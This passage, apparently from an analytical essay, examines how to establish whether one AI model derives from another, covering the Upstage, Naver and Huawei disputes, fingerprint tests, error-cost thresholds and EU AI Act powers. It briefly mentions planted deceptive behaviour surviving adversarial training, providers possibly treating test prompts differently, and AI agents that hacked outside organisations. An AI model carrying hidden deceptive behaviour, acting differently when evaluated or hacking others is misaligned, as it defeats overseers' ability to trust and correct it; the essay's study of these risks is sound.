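Ko apologised by 3 January, accepting that the similarity of these values alone could not show shared weights. He had already narrowed his claim. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports him saying that Upstage appeared to have used most of GLM's training code without disclosing the source. Kim replied that developers don't publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. He acknowledged that Upstage had used open-source code from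 Hugging Face for running the model, and said it had since corrected the attribution. Shared code would not make Solar a derivative under Cisco's definition.

### Naver's vision encoder

Within days, developers were discussing a similar comparison for another entrant, Naver Cloud. Its model HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think has a vision encoder, a separate network that converts images into lists of numbers for the language model. Lee reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a correlation of about 98.98% with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family.

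Here, removing the mean hardly changed the score, so a shared mean did not produce the cosine. For Solar and GLM, where it did, the correlation fell to almost nothing. The correlation here is also too large to be chance. Two unrelated lists of *n* independent numbers typically have a chance correlation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 multipliers in one of Solar's lists and 0.001 for a million weights. The encoder was also a substantial part of the model, reportedly about 12% of its weights.

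The cosine even gives a rough idea of how much Naver had changed the encoder. If further training adds a change *ΔW* at right angles to the original weights *W*, then

cos = 1/√(1 + (|*ΔW*|/|*W*|)²).

An exact copy would have a cosine of 1. A cosine of 0.9951 corresponds to a change about 10% as large as the original weights, which suggests that Naver took Qwen's trained encoder and trained it further.

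Naver's technical report, *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), fits this reading. It says the encoder remained "unfrozen", meaning that training could change its weights, so that it could learn Korean landmarks and dense Korean text. The comparison of weights was useful because the report credits Qwen2.5-VL with the encoder's architecture, and a reader could easily conclude from this that Naver had borrowed only the design.

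Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder and called it a strategic choice. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had developed the language model, the "brain", entirely by itself. The measurements provided no evidence about the language model, so they supported a link to Qwen only for the encoder.

### How the ministry applied its "from scratch" rule

After Naver confirmed the link, the dispute was about the "from scratch" rule. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* quotes a ministry official as saying, about a week before the decision, that the ministry had set no specific criteria for the term. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver, which had passed the performance benchmarks.

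Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails to Advance* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation at the briefing. A team had to initialise the weights and then train them itself. Using an outside encoder was common and not a problem in principle, but Naver had used the weights of its video and audio encoders "as-is", frozen. The ministry cited Naver's own technical report for this.

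Naver's published reports differ slightly from the ministry's answer. Digital Today writes that Naver regarded as its main entry another model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni, which handles sound as well as images. According to *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), that model's audio encoder did stay frozen throughout training, but Naver trained the vision encoder further. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, says Naver took the audio encoder from the Qwen family. The encoder's developers had started it from Whisper, a speech model from OpenAI. The ministry may have relied on a different document, or its officials may have combined the two encoders in a short answer.

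The difference didn't change the outcome for Naver, because the ministry gave two versions of its test and Naver failed both. The first requires a team to start from random weights, so both encoders fail, however much training Naver added. The second rules out only frozen weights, so the vision encoder passes but the audio encoder fails. A future entrant that retrains Qwen's vision encoder and borrows nothing else would fail the first version and pass the second. The ministry promised more specific standards, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

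The ministry said it had applied the same standard to the other teams. Upstage and SK Telecom had both been criticized for how they credited other developers' work. The ministry's experts saw this as an ethical shortcoming but not a reason to fail either model, and both companies advanced.

Some academics questioned whether a rule about starting weights served the project's purpose. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the right to modify and operate a model independently mattered more. Under that test, the investigator would examine Qwen's licence instead of its weights. Naver declined to re-enter the competition. It has since built its own vision encoder, which it describes in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

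### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The case against Huawei used a more indirect measurement. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), which alleged that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE, a model it had released days earlier, by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some of the model's many small networks. In upcycling, a developer copies the networks of an ordinary model to make the experts, then continues training.

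Yoon and colleagues introduced the layer-spread score, which correlates two models' curves of attention-weight spread instead of comparing individual weights. The correlations for the four kinds of attention table were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs among 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

Pangu's score of 0.927 would be strong evidence if that background were representative, but the 13 other models listed in the experiments were nine Qwen models, three Llama models and OLMoE. This is a narrow sample of how independent developers' models compare. Scores within the Qwen family also ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the highest were already close to Pangu's.

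Yoon and colleagues checked the method on several models with documented parents, including an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had made by upcycling, and the curves matched well. This shows that the method can detect a derivative, but the strength of the accusation depends on how often unrelated models match equally well.

In the retest by Chen, Shang and Liu, six of 27 independent pairs scored above 0.9, which suggests that unrelated models score this high fairly often. If 22% of unrelated pairs do, such a score multiplies the odds of a link by at most 1/0.22, or about 4.5. Someone who put the odds at 1 to 9 before the measurement should afterwards put them at no better than 1 to 2. The 22% is uncertain because it comes from only 27 pairs, none of which included Pangu.

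Correlation removes a shared mean, but not a shared trend. Suppose the weights in most models become more spread out with depth, for reasons unrelated to ancestry. If each curve is the sum of a common trend with standard deviation *t* and its own variation with standard deviation *v*, the expected correlation is

*t*²/(*t*² + *v*²).

This has the same form as the cosine formula, and it reaches 0.927 when *v* is about 28% of *t*. The usual p-value for a correlation doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that layers are independent observations, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar values.

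The remaining evidence was mixed. Yoon and colleagues found a similar resemblance in the feed-forward tables, the part of each layer outside attention, but used only one pair of Qwen models to illustrate the normal variation. They also noted that Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen and guessed that Huawei had randomly initialised the entries that didn't match. That is possible, but it means the theory depends on an extra assumption. Zhang (2025) reports that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team. This is good evidence that Huawei reused some code, but it doesn't show where the weights came from.

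Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the company said it had not built Pangu by further training another developer's model. Huawei said it had developed and trained Pangu on its own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the company said it had followed the relevant standards when it used other open-source code.

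HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder notes that an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the dispute took place in the press, and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. They cite this as a reason for building modelDNA, which prints a background distribution beside each score.

The evidence is not enough to decide the Pangu case. The correlation justified an investigation, and Huawei denied the claim without presenting the kind of records that Upstage did. Comparing the two models' attention weights directly, or the hidden units in Pangu's experts with those in Qwen, would have been more informative, because upcycling copies the weights. But a negative result might not have cleared Huawei, because Yoon and colleagues cite 13 trillion tokens of training for Pangu, which could have obscured any similarity. Llemma's link to Llama 2 was still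 unmistakable in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but Llemma had gone through only 750 billion tokens of further training.

### Checking fingerprints against documented ancestry

Testing a fingerprint on a set of models whose ancestry is already documented is fairer than testing it on one disputed pair. In August 2026, Chang and colleagues at Cisco and VAIL did this with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. They asked whether the Nemotron models with Qwen base weights have more Qwen models among their closest matches than other Nemotron models do.

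VAIL's fingerprints came from models' behaviour, whereas Cisco's came from their weights. VAIL runs a model on a fixed set of input tokens and records the raw scores it produces, so the model's written answers alone are not enough. It then uses the scores to extract a linear approximation of how the model turns inputs into outputs. The fingerprint lists the magnitudes of this approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly it stretches or shrinks certain directions. Comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

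For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues found the 15 nearest models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the 100 nearest in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They then divided Qwen's share of these neighbours by its share of the whole catalogue. A ratio of 1 means that Qwen models are as common among the neighbours as in the catalogue overall.

| Documented base weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Times the expected share | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Times the expected share |
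|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

The 95% intervals for the two Qwen-based results were 1.46 to 2.02 and 1.53 to 2.24. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, scored 0.81 by Cisco's method and 1.00 by VAIL's. Meta's models scored 0.30 and 0.15, respectively.

To test the order of the three groups, Chang and colleagues kept each model's Qwen share but shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. In Cisco's data, no shuffle fitted the predicted order as well as the real labels did, and in VAIL's data only one did. The resulting p-values, 0.00001 and 0.00002, may be too low because several Nemotron models are variants from the same series and so aren't independent evidence.

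The group pattern is clear, but individual models vary too much for the pattern to identify a particular model's parent. In VAIL's data, the share of a model's neighbours that were Qwen models ranged from 0% to 54% for models with Qwen base weights and from 1% to 38% for models with NVIDIA's own. In Cisco's data, the share ranged from 7% to 33% in both groups. If a third of a model's neighbours are Qwen models, it could belong to either group.

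The interval for VAIL's average implies that the Qwen shares of individual Qwen-based models have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Averaging over 27 models reduces the uncertainty to about 2.7 points, so the average is informative. But the averages of the Qwen and NVIDIA groups differ by only 7.7 points. If both groups vary equally and follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Qwen-based model has a higher Qwen share than a randomly chosen NVIDIA-based one only about 65% of the time.

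NVIDIA documents using text generated by Qwen models, and training on that text might explain why the VAIL figure is higher for models with NVIDIA's own weights. The higher figure could also come from differences between the catalogues or the fingerprints. Chang and colleagues say their analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

To label a pair as linked, Cisco's Constitution requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the checkpoints, or an authoritative third-party analysis. A neighbour count is not enough. Chang and colleagues therefore took each Nemotron model's ancestry from its release documents and used the fingerprints only as a check. For AceReason-Nemotron-7B, many Qwen neighbours would be consistent with the documented parent but would not show which Qwen model supplied the weights or whether another developer had modified them first.

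## Choosing the standard of proof from the cost of each error

An agency often has to decide what to do about a model while its ancestry is still uncertain. It could warn users about an inherited flaw, open an inspection or ban the model. A mistaken warning does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so a warning needs less evidence. Chang and colleagues, for example, think a fingerprint match can justify further inquiry.

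### Who pays for each error

A false link mostly hurts the accused developer and its customers. Upstage had to defend itself in public the day after a competitor accused it, and could have lost its place in a national competition. A customer that withdraws a product because of a false link pays for a replacement it didn't need.

The agency loses staff time when a false link leads to an inspection. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the EU's new team has 38 people. If an inspection takes four person-weeks (an invented figure) and each person works 44 weeks a year, inspections for 100 false links would take about a quarter of the team's year.

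The people hurt by a missed link usually don't know about it. Users keep running a model with a flaw that its base model's developer has already announced. If a company crosses the EU's one-third threshold unnoticed, nobody makes it carry out a provider's duties. When a vendor evades a rule about a model's origin, the vendors who complied lose business to it.

The accuser often loses nothing from either error. A rival can benefit from a false claim even if it apologises later, and an agency that bans a model doesn't lose the model's revenue. The calculation below should therefore include everyone's losses.

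### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that a link is real. *C*_false is the cost of acting on a false link, and *C*_missed is the cost of failing to act on a real one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C*_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pC*_missed. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_false/(*C*_false + *C*_missed).

The figures in the following two examples are invented. Suppose a needless security notice does 1 unit of harm, because the recipient spends a day checking a model that turns out to be fine, and a missing notice does 20. The agency should send the notice when *p* is above 1/21, or about 5%. If wrongly banning a model does 50 units of harm and wrongly leaving it on sale does 10, the agency should ban the model when *p* is above 50/60, or about 83%.

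If investigators estimate a 40% probability of a link, that is enough to justify the notice but not the ban. Sending the notice has an expected cost of 0.6 units, compared with 8 for not sending it. Imposing the ban has an expected cost of 30 units, compared with 4 for not imposing it.

The standard of proof depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other, so it can be set even when nobody can put either error in money terms. If a missing notice is at least ten times as bad as a needless one, a probability of about 9% is enough to require a notice. The probability must be for the relationship that the rule covers. For example, a 95% chance that two models share weights doesn't show whether a rule about distillation applies.

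Temporary measures need less evidence than permanent ones because the agency can reverse them. If a short suspension does 5 units of harm when the link is false and prevents 10 when it is real, it is justified once the probability of a real link exceeds 33%. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for enforcing the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, makes a similar allowance. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement on first examination. Deriving one model from another is not itself an infringement, so the Commission would also have to identify a duty that the provider had broken.

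### Recalling the descendants of a flawed model

Suppose 10,000 models are in use and 300 of them descend from a base model with a serious flaw. A test finds 85% of the descendants and wrongly flags 2% of the other models. It finds 255 descendants, misses 45 and wrongly flags 194 of the 9,700 other models. Only 57% of the 449 flagged models are descendants.

That is far above the 5% needed for a notice but below the 83% needed for a ban. An unflagged model has a 0.5% chance of being a descendant, which justifies neither.

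The agency could run a second test on the 449 flagged models. If this test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 217 of the 255 descendants and four of the 194 unrelated models, so about 98% of the models flagged by both tests are descendants. The table shows the total cost of each policy, based on the costs above and excluding the cost of the tests.

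| Policy | Unrelated models acted on | Descendants missed | Cost if the action is a notice | Cost if the action is a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on no models | 0 | 300 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Act on every model the first test flags | 194 | 45 | 1,094 | 10,150 |
| Act only on models that both tests flag | 4 | 83 | 1,664 | 1,030 |

Banning every model that the first test flags would be worse than banning none, but adding the second test makes bans worthwhile. The agency runs the second test 449 times, which reduces the total cost of errors from 3,000 to 1,030 units, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 4.4 units per model.

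Requiring both tests before sending notices makes the result worse. It prevents 190 needless notices but also 38 that users needed. The 228 models that only the first test flagged still each have a 17% chance of being descendants. The agency should therefore notify the users of all 449 models that the first test flagged, and consider a ban only for the 221 that both tests flagged.

These results assume that the two tests make independent errors. Suppose half of the 194 false flags are siblings of the flawed model, which share its parent but never received the flaw. A second weight test would probably flag all of them again. Both tests would then flag about 99 models that don't descend from the flawed one, and only 69% of the models flagged twice would be descendants, which is too few to justify a ban. Training records would be more useful as a second check. Testing each model for the flaw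 itself would be better still, if the agency knows what triggers it.

### Should doubtful cases count as unrelated?

Cisco labels doubtful pairs "provenance-independent". It reasons that a false link has immediate consequences, such as a licensing accusation or an incident notice sent to customers, while manual reviews, licence audits and forensic analysis will catch a missed one. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. They won't release a version of their tool, modelDNA, if it reports any match between independent models in their artificial test set, and they describe this check as a matter of defamation risk.

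This makes sense for a tool that publishes its verdicts. modelDNA's threshold for reporting a match is a probability of 0.90, which is right if a false link does nine times as much harm as a missed one. That ratio seems reasonable for a public accusation of copying. In the security notice example, though, a missed link does 20 times as much harm as a false one, so a tool set at 0.90 would leave out many models whose users should hear about the flaw.

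Cisco's argument also depends on how often someone catches a missed link later. If later checks catch a share *r* of missed links in time, the expected cost of a missing notice falls from 20 to 20(1 − *r*). The threshold then rises from 5% to 33% if *r* is 90%, but only to 9% if *r* is 50%. Cisco doesn't estimate *r* in its announcement, and recording a pair as independent probably lowers it, because reviewers have less reason to look again.

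Bin Adil and Aamir's examples suggest that *r* may be low. In June 2024, developers found that Llama3-V was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Three months later, a comparison of weights discredited the claims made for Reflection-70B, a widely promoted fine-tune. They write that each investigation took place because someone with the right skills "happened to spend a weekend on it".

Further training may not remove an inherited flaw either. In one experiment cited by Chang and colleagues, planted deceptive behaviour survived even adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The developer of a derivative could do careful safety training and still pass on a flaw it did not know about. Ordinary defects may fade more easily than these flaws, which researchers designed to persist, as a saboteur would.

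A better default is to record a doubtful pair as undecidable. This describes the evidence without prescribing a response. An agency could respond to a single undecidable finding by sending a security notice, postponing a ban and asking for records.

modelDNA already abstains in many cases, but its wording isn't always careful enough. A buyer who read its "no match" verdict on SOLAR-10.7B, but not the note about layer counts, might think the tool had cleared the model. "Undecidable: different number of layers" would have been clearer.

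A finding of "undecidable" can also become an excuse for leaving a case open forever. To prevent this, the investigator should state which evidence would settle the question, who holds it and when someone will next review the case.

### Records the EU can demand

The developer's records would often settle the matter. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its purpose and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under this article, a provider doesn't risk a fine for leaving its model's parent blank on Hugging Face, but could be fined for concealing the parent when the Commission asks.

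If the answers aren't sufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* mentions access through a programming interface or to source code. The implementing regulation also lists access to the weights and to the computers that host the model, and it allows the Commission to ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have. An expert could therefore run a weight test on a closed model such as Composer 2. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logs that would record the expert's work, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise test prompts and treat them differently.

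The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission, with or without an evaluation, ask a provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Commission's powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over advanced AI.

The Commission's powers under the AI Act have gaps when the question is lineage. Article 91 applies to the provider of a general-purpose model. A company can argue that it isn't a provider because it only lightly modified someone else's model, and the Commission may need the company's records to check that claim. A hosting company that ran the training isn't a provider unless it has models of its own. The Commission can use these powers only to assess compliance with the Act or investigate systemic risk, so a licensor can't use them to collect evidence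 for a copyright claim.

The Commission began using the powers in August 2026. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. The whistleblower channel may matter most for lineage, since an engineer who worked on a model usually knows which weights the team started from.

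By 1 September the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies, which it didn't name (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). The requests were a step before any formal investigation, and a spokesman said safety was one of their main subjects. Ten days later the same spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first real test of the rules, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

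### Contracts and confidential review

A buyer can make disclosure a condition of sale, so it doesn't need a regulator's powers. Chang and colleagues suggest that buyers ask for a model bill of materials covering base checkpoints, merges, major datasets, the models that supplied synthetic data or rewards, training services, licences, and anyone who can update the model after delivery.

A list like this is only a declaration, so the contract should make it checkable. The vendor could agree to identify each parent by the digest of its files, report any change of base model, and keep its training logs and checkpoints for the life of the contract. It could also agree to let an independent examiner inspect these records in a dispute, and to pay for a replacement if the list proves false. Small vendors may struggle to store every checkpoint, but keeping the first one and a sample of the rest would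 cost much less.

The first checkpoint is particularly useful. If a developer says training started from random weights, an examiner with the training code and the seed can usually regenerate those weights without any training. The examiner can then repeat the first stretch of training and check whether it produces the next checkpoint. If the developer started from another model, that model is easier to compare with the earliest checkpoint than with the finished model, because less training separates them. The examiner still has to connect the early checkpoints to the finished model, since a developer could present the logs of a different run.

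Developers have good reasons to keep these records from competitors. When a company faces a fine in the EU, lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can read the full file on its behalf under terms of confidentiality, while the company itself sees a version without other firms' secrets. In a private dispute, both sides could similarly agree on an examiner and a precise question, such as "Did this training run start from Base's weights?" The examiner would report the answer and the checks behind it, and keep the logs confidential.

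To assess an expert's independence before appointing them, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the choice. Finding a suitable expert may take time because many specialists work for or with a few large developers.

### Who has to prove what

An accuser normally has to prove the accusation, but this is difficult in lineage cases because the developer holds the best evidence. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) argues that AI companies' legal duties should follow control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The paper is not about the burden of proof, but control and capability apply well to it. The developer controls the training records and can produce them far more easily than an outsider can reconstruct them.

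If every developer had to prove its innocence, a rival could demand a competitor's logs based on a rumour, and a small developer that kept no logs would lose automatically. A fairer arrangement has two stages. First, the accuser has to present a result that unrelated models rarely produce, measured against a suitable background distribution. The developer has to show its records only after that, and only to a confidential examiner. Ko's first accusation against Upstage would have failed at the first stage, because an unrelated model scored just as high.

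If the developer refuses, the strength of that evidence depends on how often innocent developers would refuse. Suppose 90% of innocent developers would hand over their records, compared with 30% of those hiding a link. A refusal is then seven times as likely from a guilty developer (70% against 10%), which would raise a 40% probability to 82%, just short of the threshold for the ban. If only half of innocent developers had kept usable records, the ratio would be 1.4 and the probability would rise only to 48%. A legal duty to keep records would therefore make a refusal more informative.

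An empty metadata field is much weaker evidence than a refusal, because most models on Hugging Face have an empty field. modelDNA reports an inconsistency only when the weights contradict a developer's explicit claim, not when the developer has said nothing. That rule seems right for a public tool, but it would be too generous to a provider that has ignored a formal request.

### Reporting the strength of the evidence

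Forensic scientists have faced similar problems with fingerprints and DNA, and many now report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. In the recall example, the test flags 85% of descendants and 2% of unrelated models, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 42.5. The examiner can report this figure without knowing how common descendants are or how harmful a mistake would be.

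The agency then combines the ratio with the other evidence. In the recall, the odds before the test were about 1 to 32, so a flag brings them to 1.3 to 1, or 57%. If a leaked file had already made the odds even for one model, the same flag would raise its probability to 98%. It is therefore a mistake, known in court as the prosecutor's fallacy, to infer from a 2% false-flag rate that every flagged model is 98% likely to be a descendant.

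A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, and an examiner should name both. A weight test might give overwhelming evidence that Code derives from Med when the alternative is that they are independent. If the alternative is that they are siblings, the same result has a ratio of about 1, so it favors neither explanation.

Human error also limits how strong the evidence can be. If examiners compare the wrong files once in 1,000 cases, and this produces a false match, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 1,000, even when the software reports a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁷. Having a second examiner download the files again and repeat the test strengthens the finding more than running more shuffles.

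Searching a large collection also risks a false match. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings after a database search found that his fingerprint closely resembled one from the investigation. Similarly, the best match in a catalogue of thousands of models can look convincing even when the real parent isn't in the catalogue. Examiners should therefore report how many candidates they searched and whether anyone suspected the identified parent beforehand.

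modelDNA's standard wording is that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a named model. This avoids an accusation, but the phrase is too vague on its own, because the same evidence may be consistent with several other explanations. A reader needs to know how much better derivation explains the result than each alternative does.

### A sample finding

In this invented example, the developer of Med has not declared a parent model, and a security agency wants to know whether Med derives from Base, which has a known flaw.

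The finding that Med 1.0 derives from Base justifies a security notice asking Med's users to test for the flaw. It does not by itself justify a ban, because nobody has yet shown that Med inherited the flaw. The examiner did not investigate that, or whether Med's developer had a licence. According to the finding, Med's developer took Base's finished weights, or a late checkpoint from the same training run, and trained them further. The examiner chose Base as the only candidate before testing, and a shuffle test with 999 shuffles gave a p-value of 0.001, the lowest it can give. A second examiner downloaded both models again and got the same result. Independent models produce this result once in 1,000 tests. In a published trial, the test found all 69 related pairs, so it probably misses fewer than 4% of links between similar models. The result is therefore about 1,000 times as probable if Med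 derives from Base as it is if the models are independent. The test can't distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling, but Base's developer showed the examiner the random weights from which Base started, so Base has no parent and doesn't derive from Med. A shared random seed could also cause a match, but Med's weights are far closer to Base's finished weights than to its starting ones. The examiner sent Med's developer the draft finding, the test code and the digests of both models, and allowed 21 days for a response. The developer accepted the link and said that an employee had forgotten to fill in the parent field.
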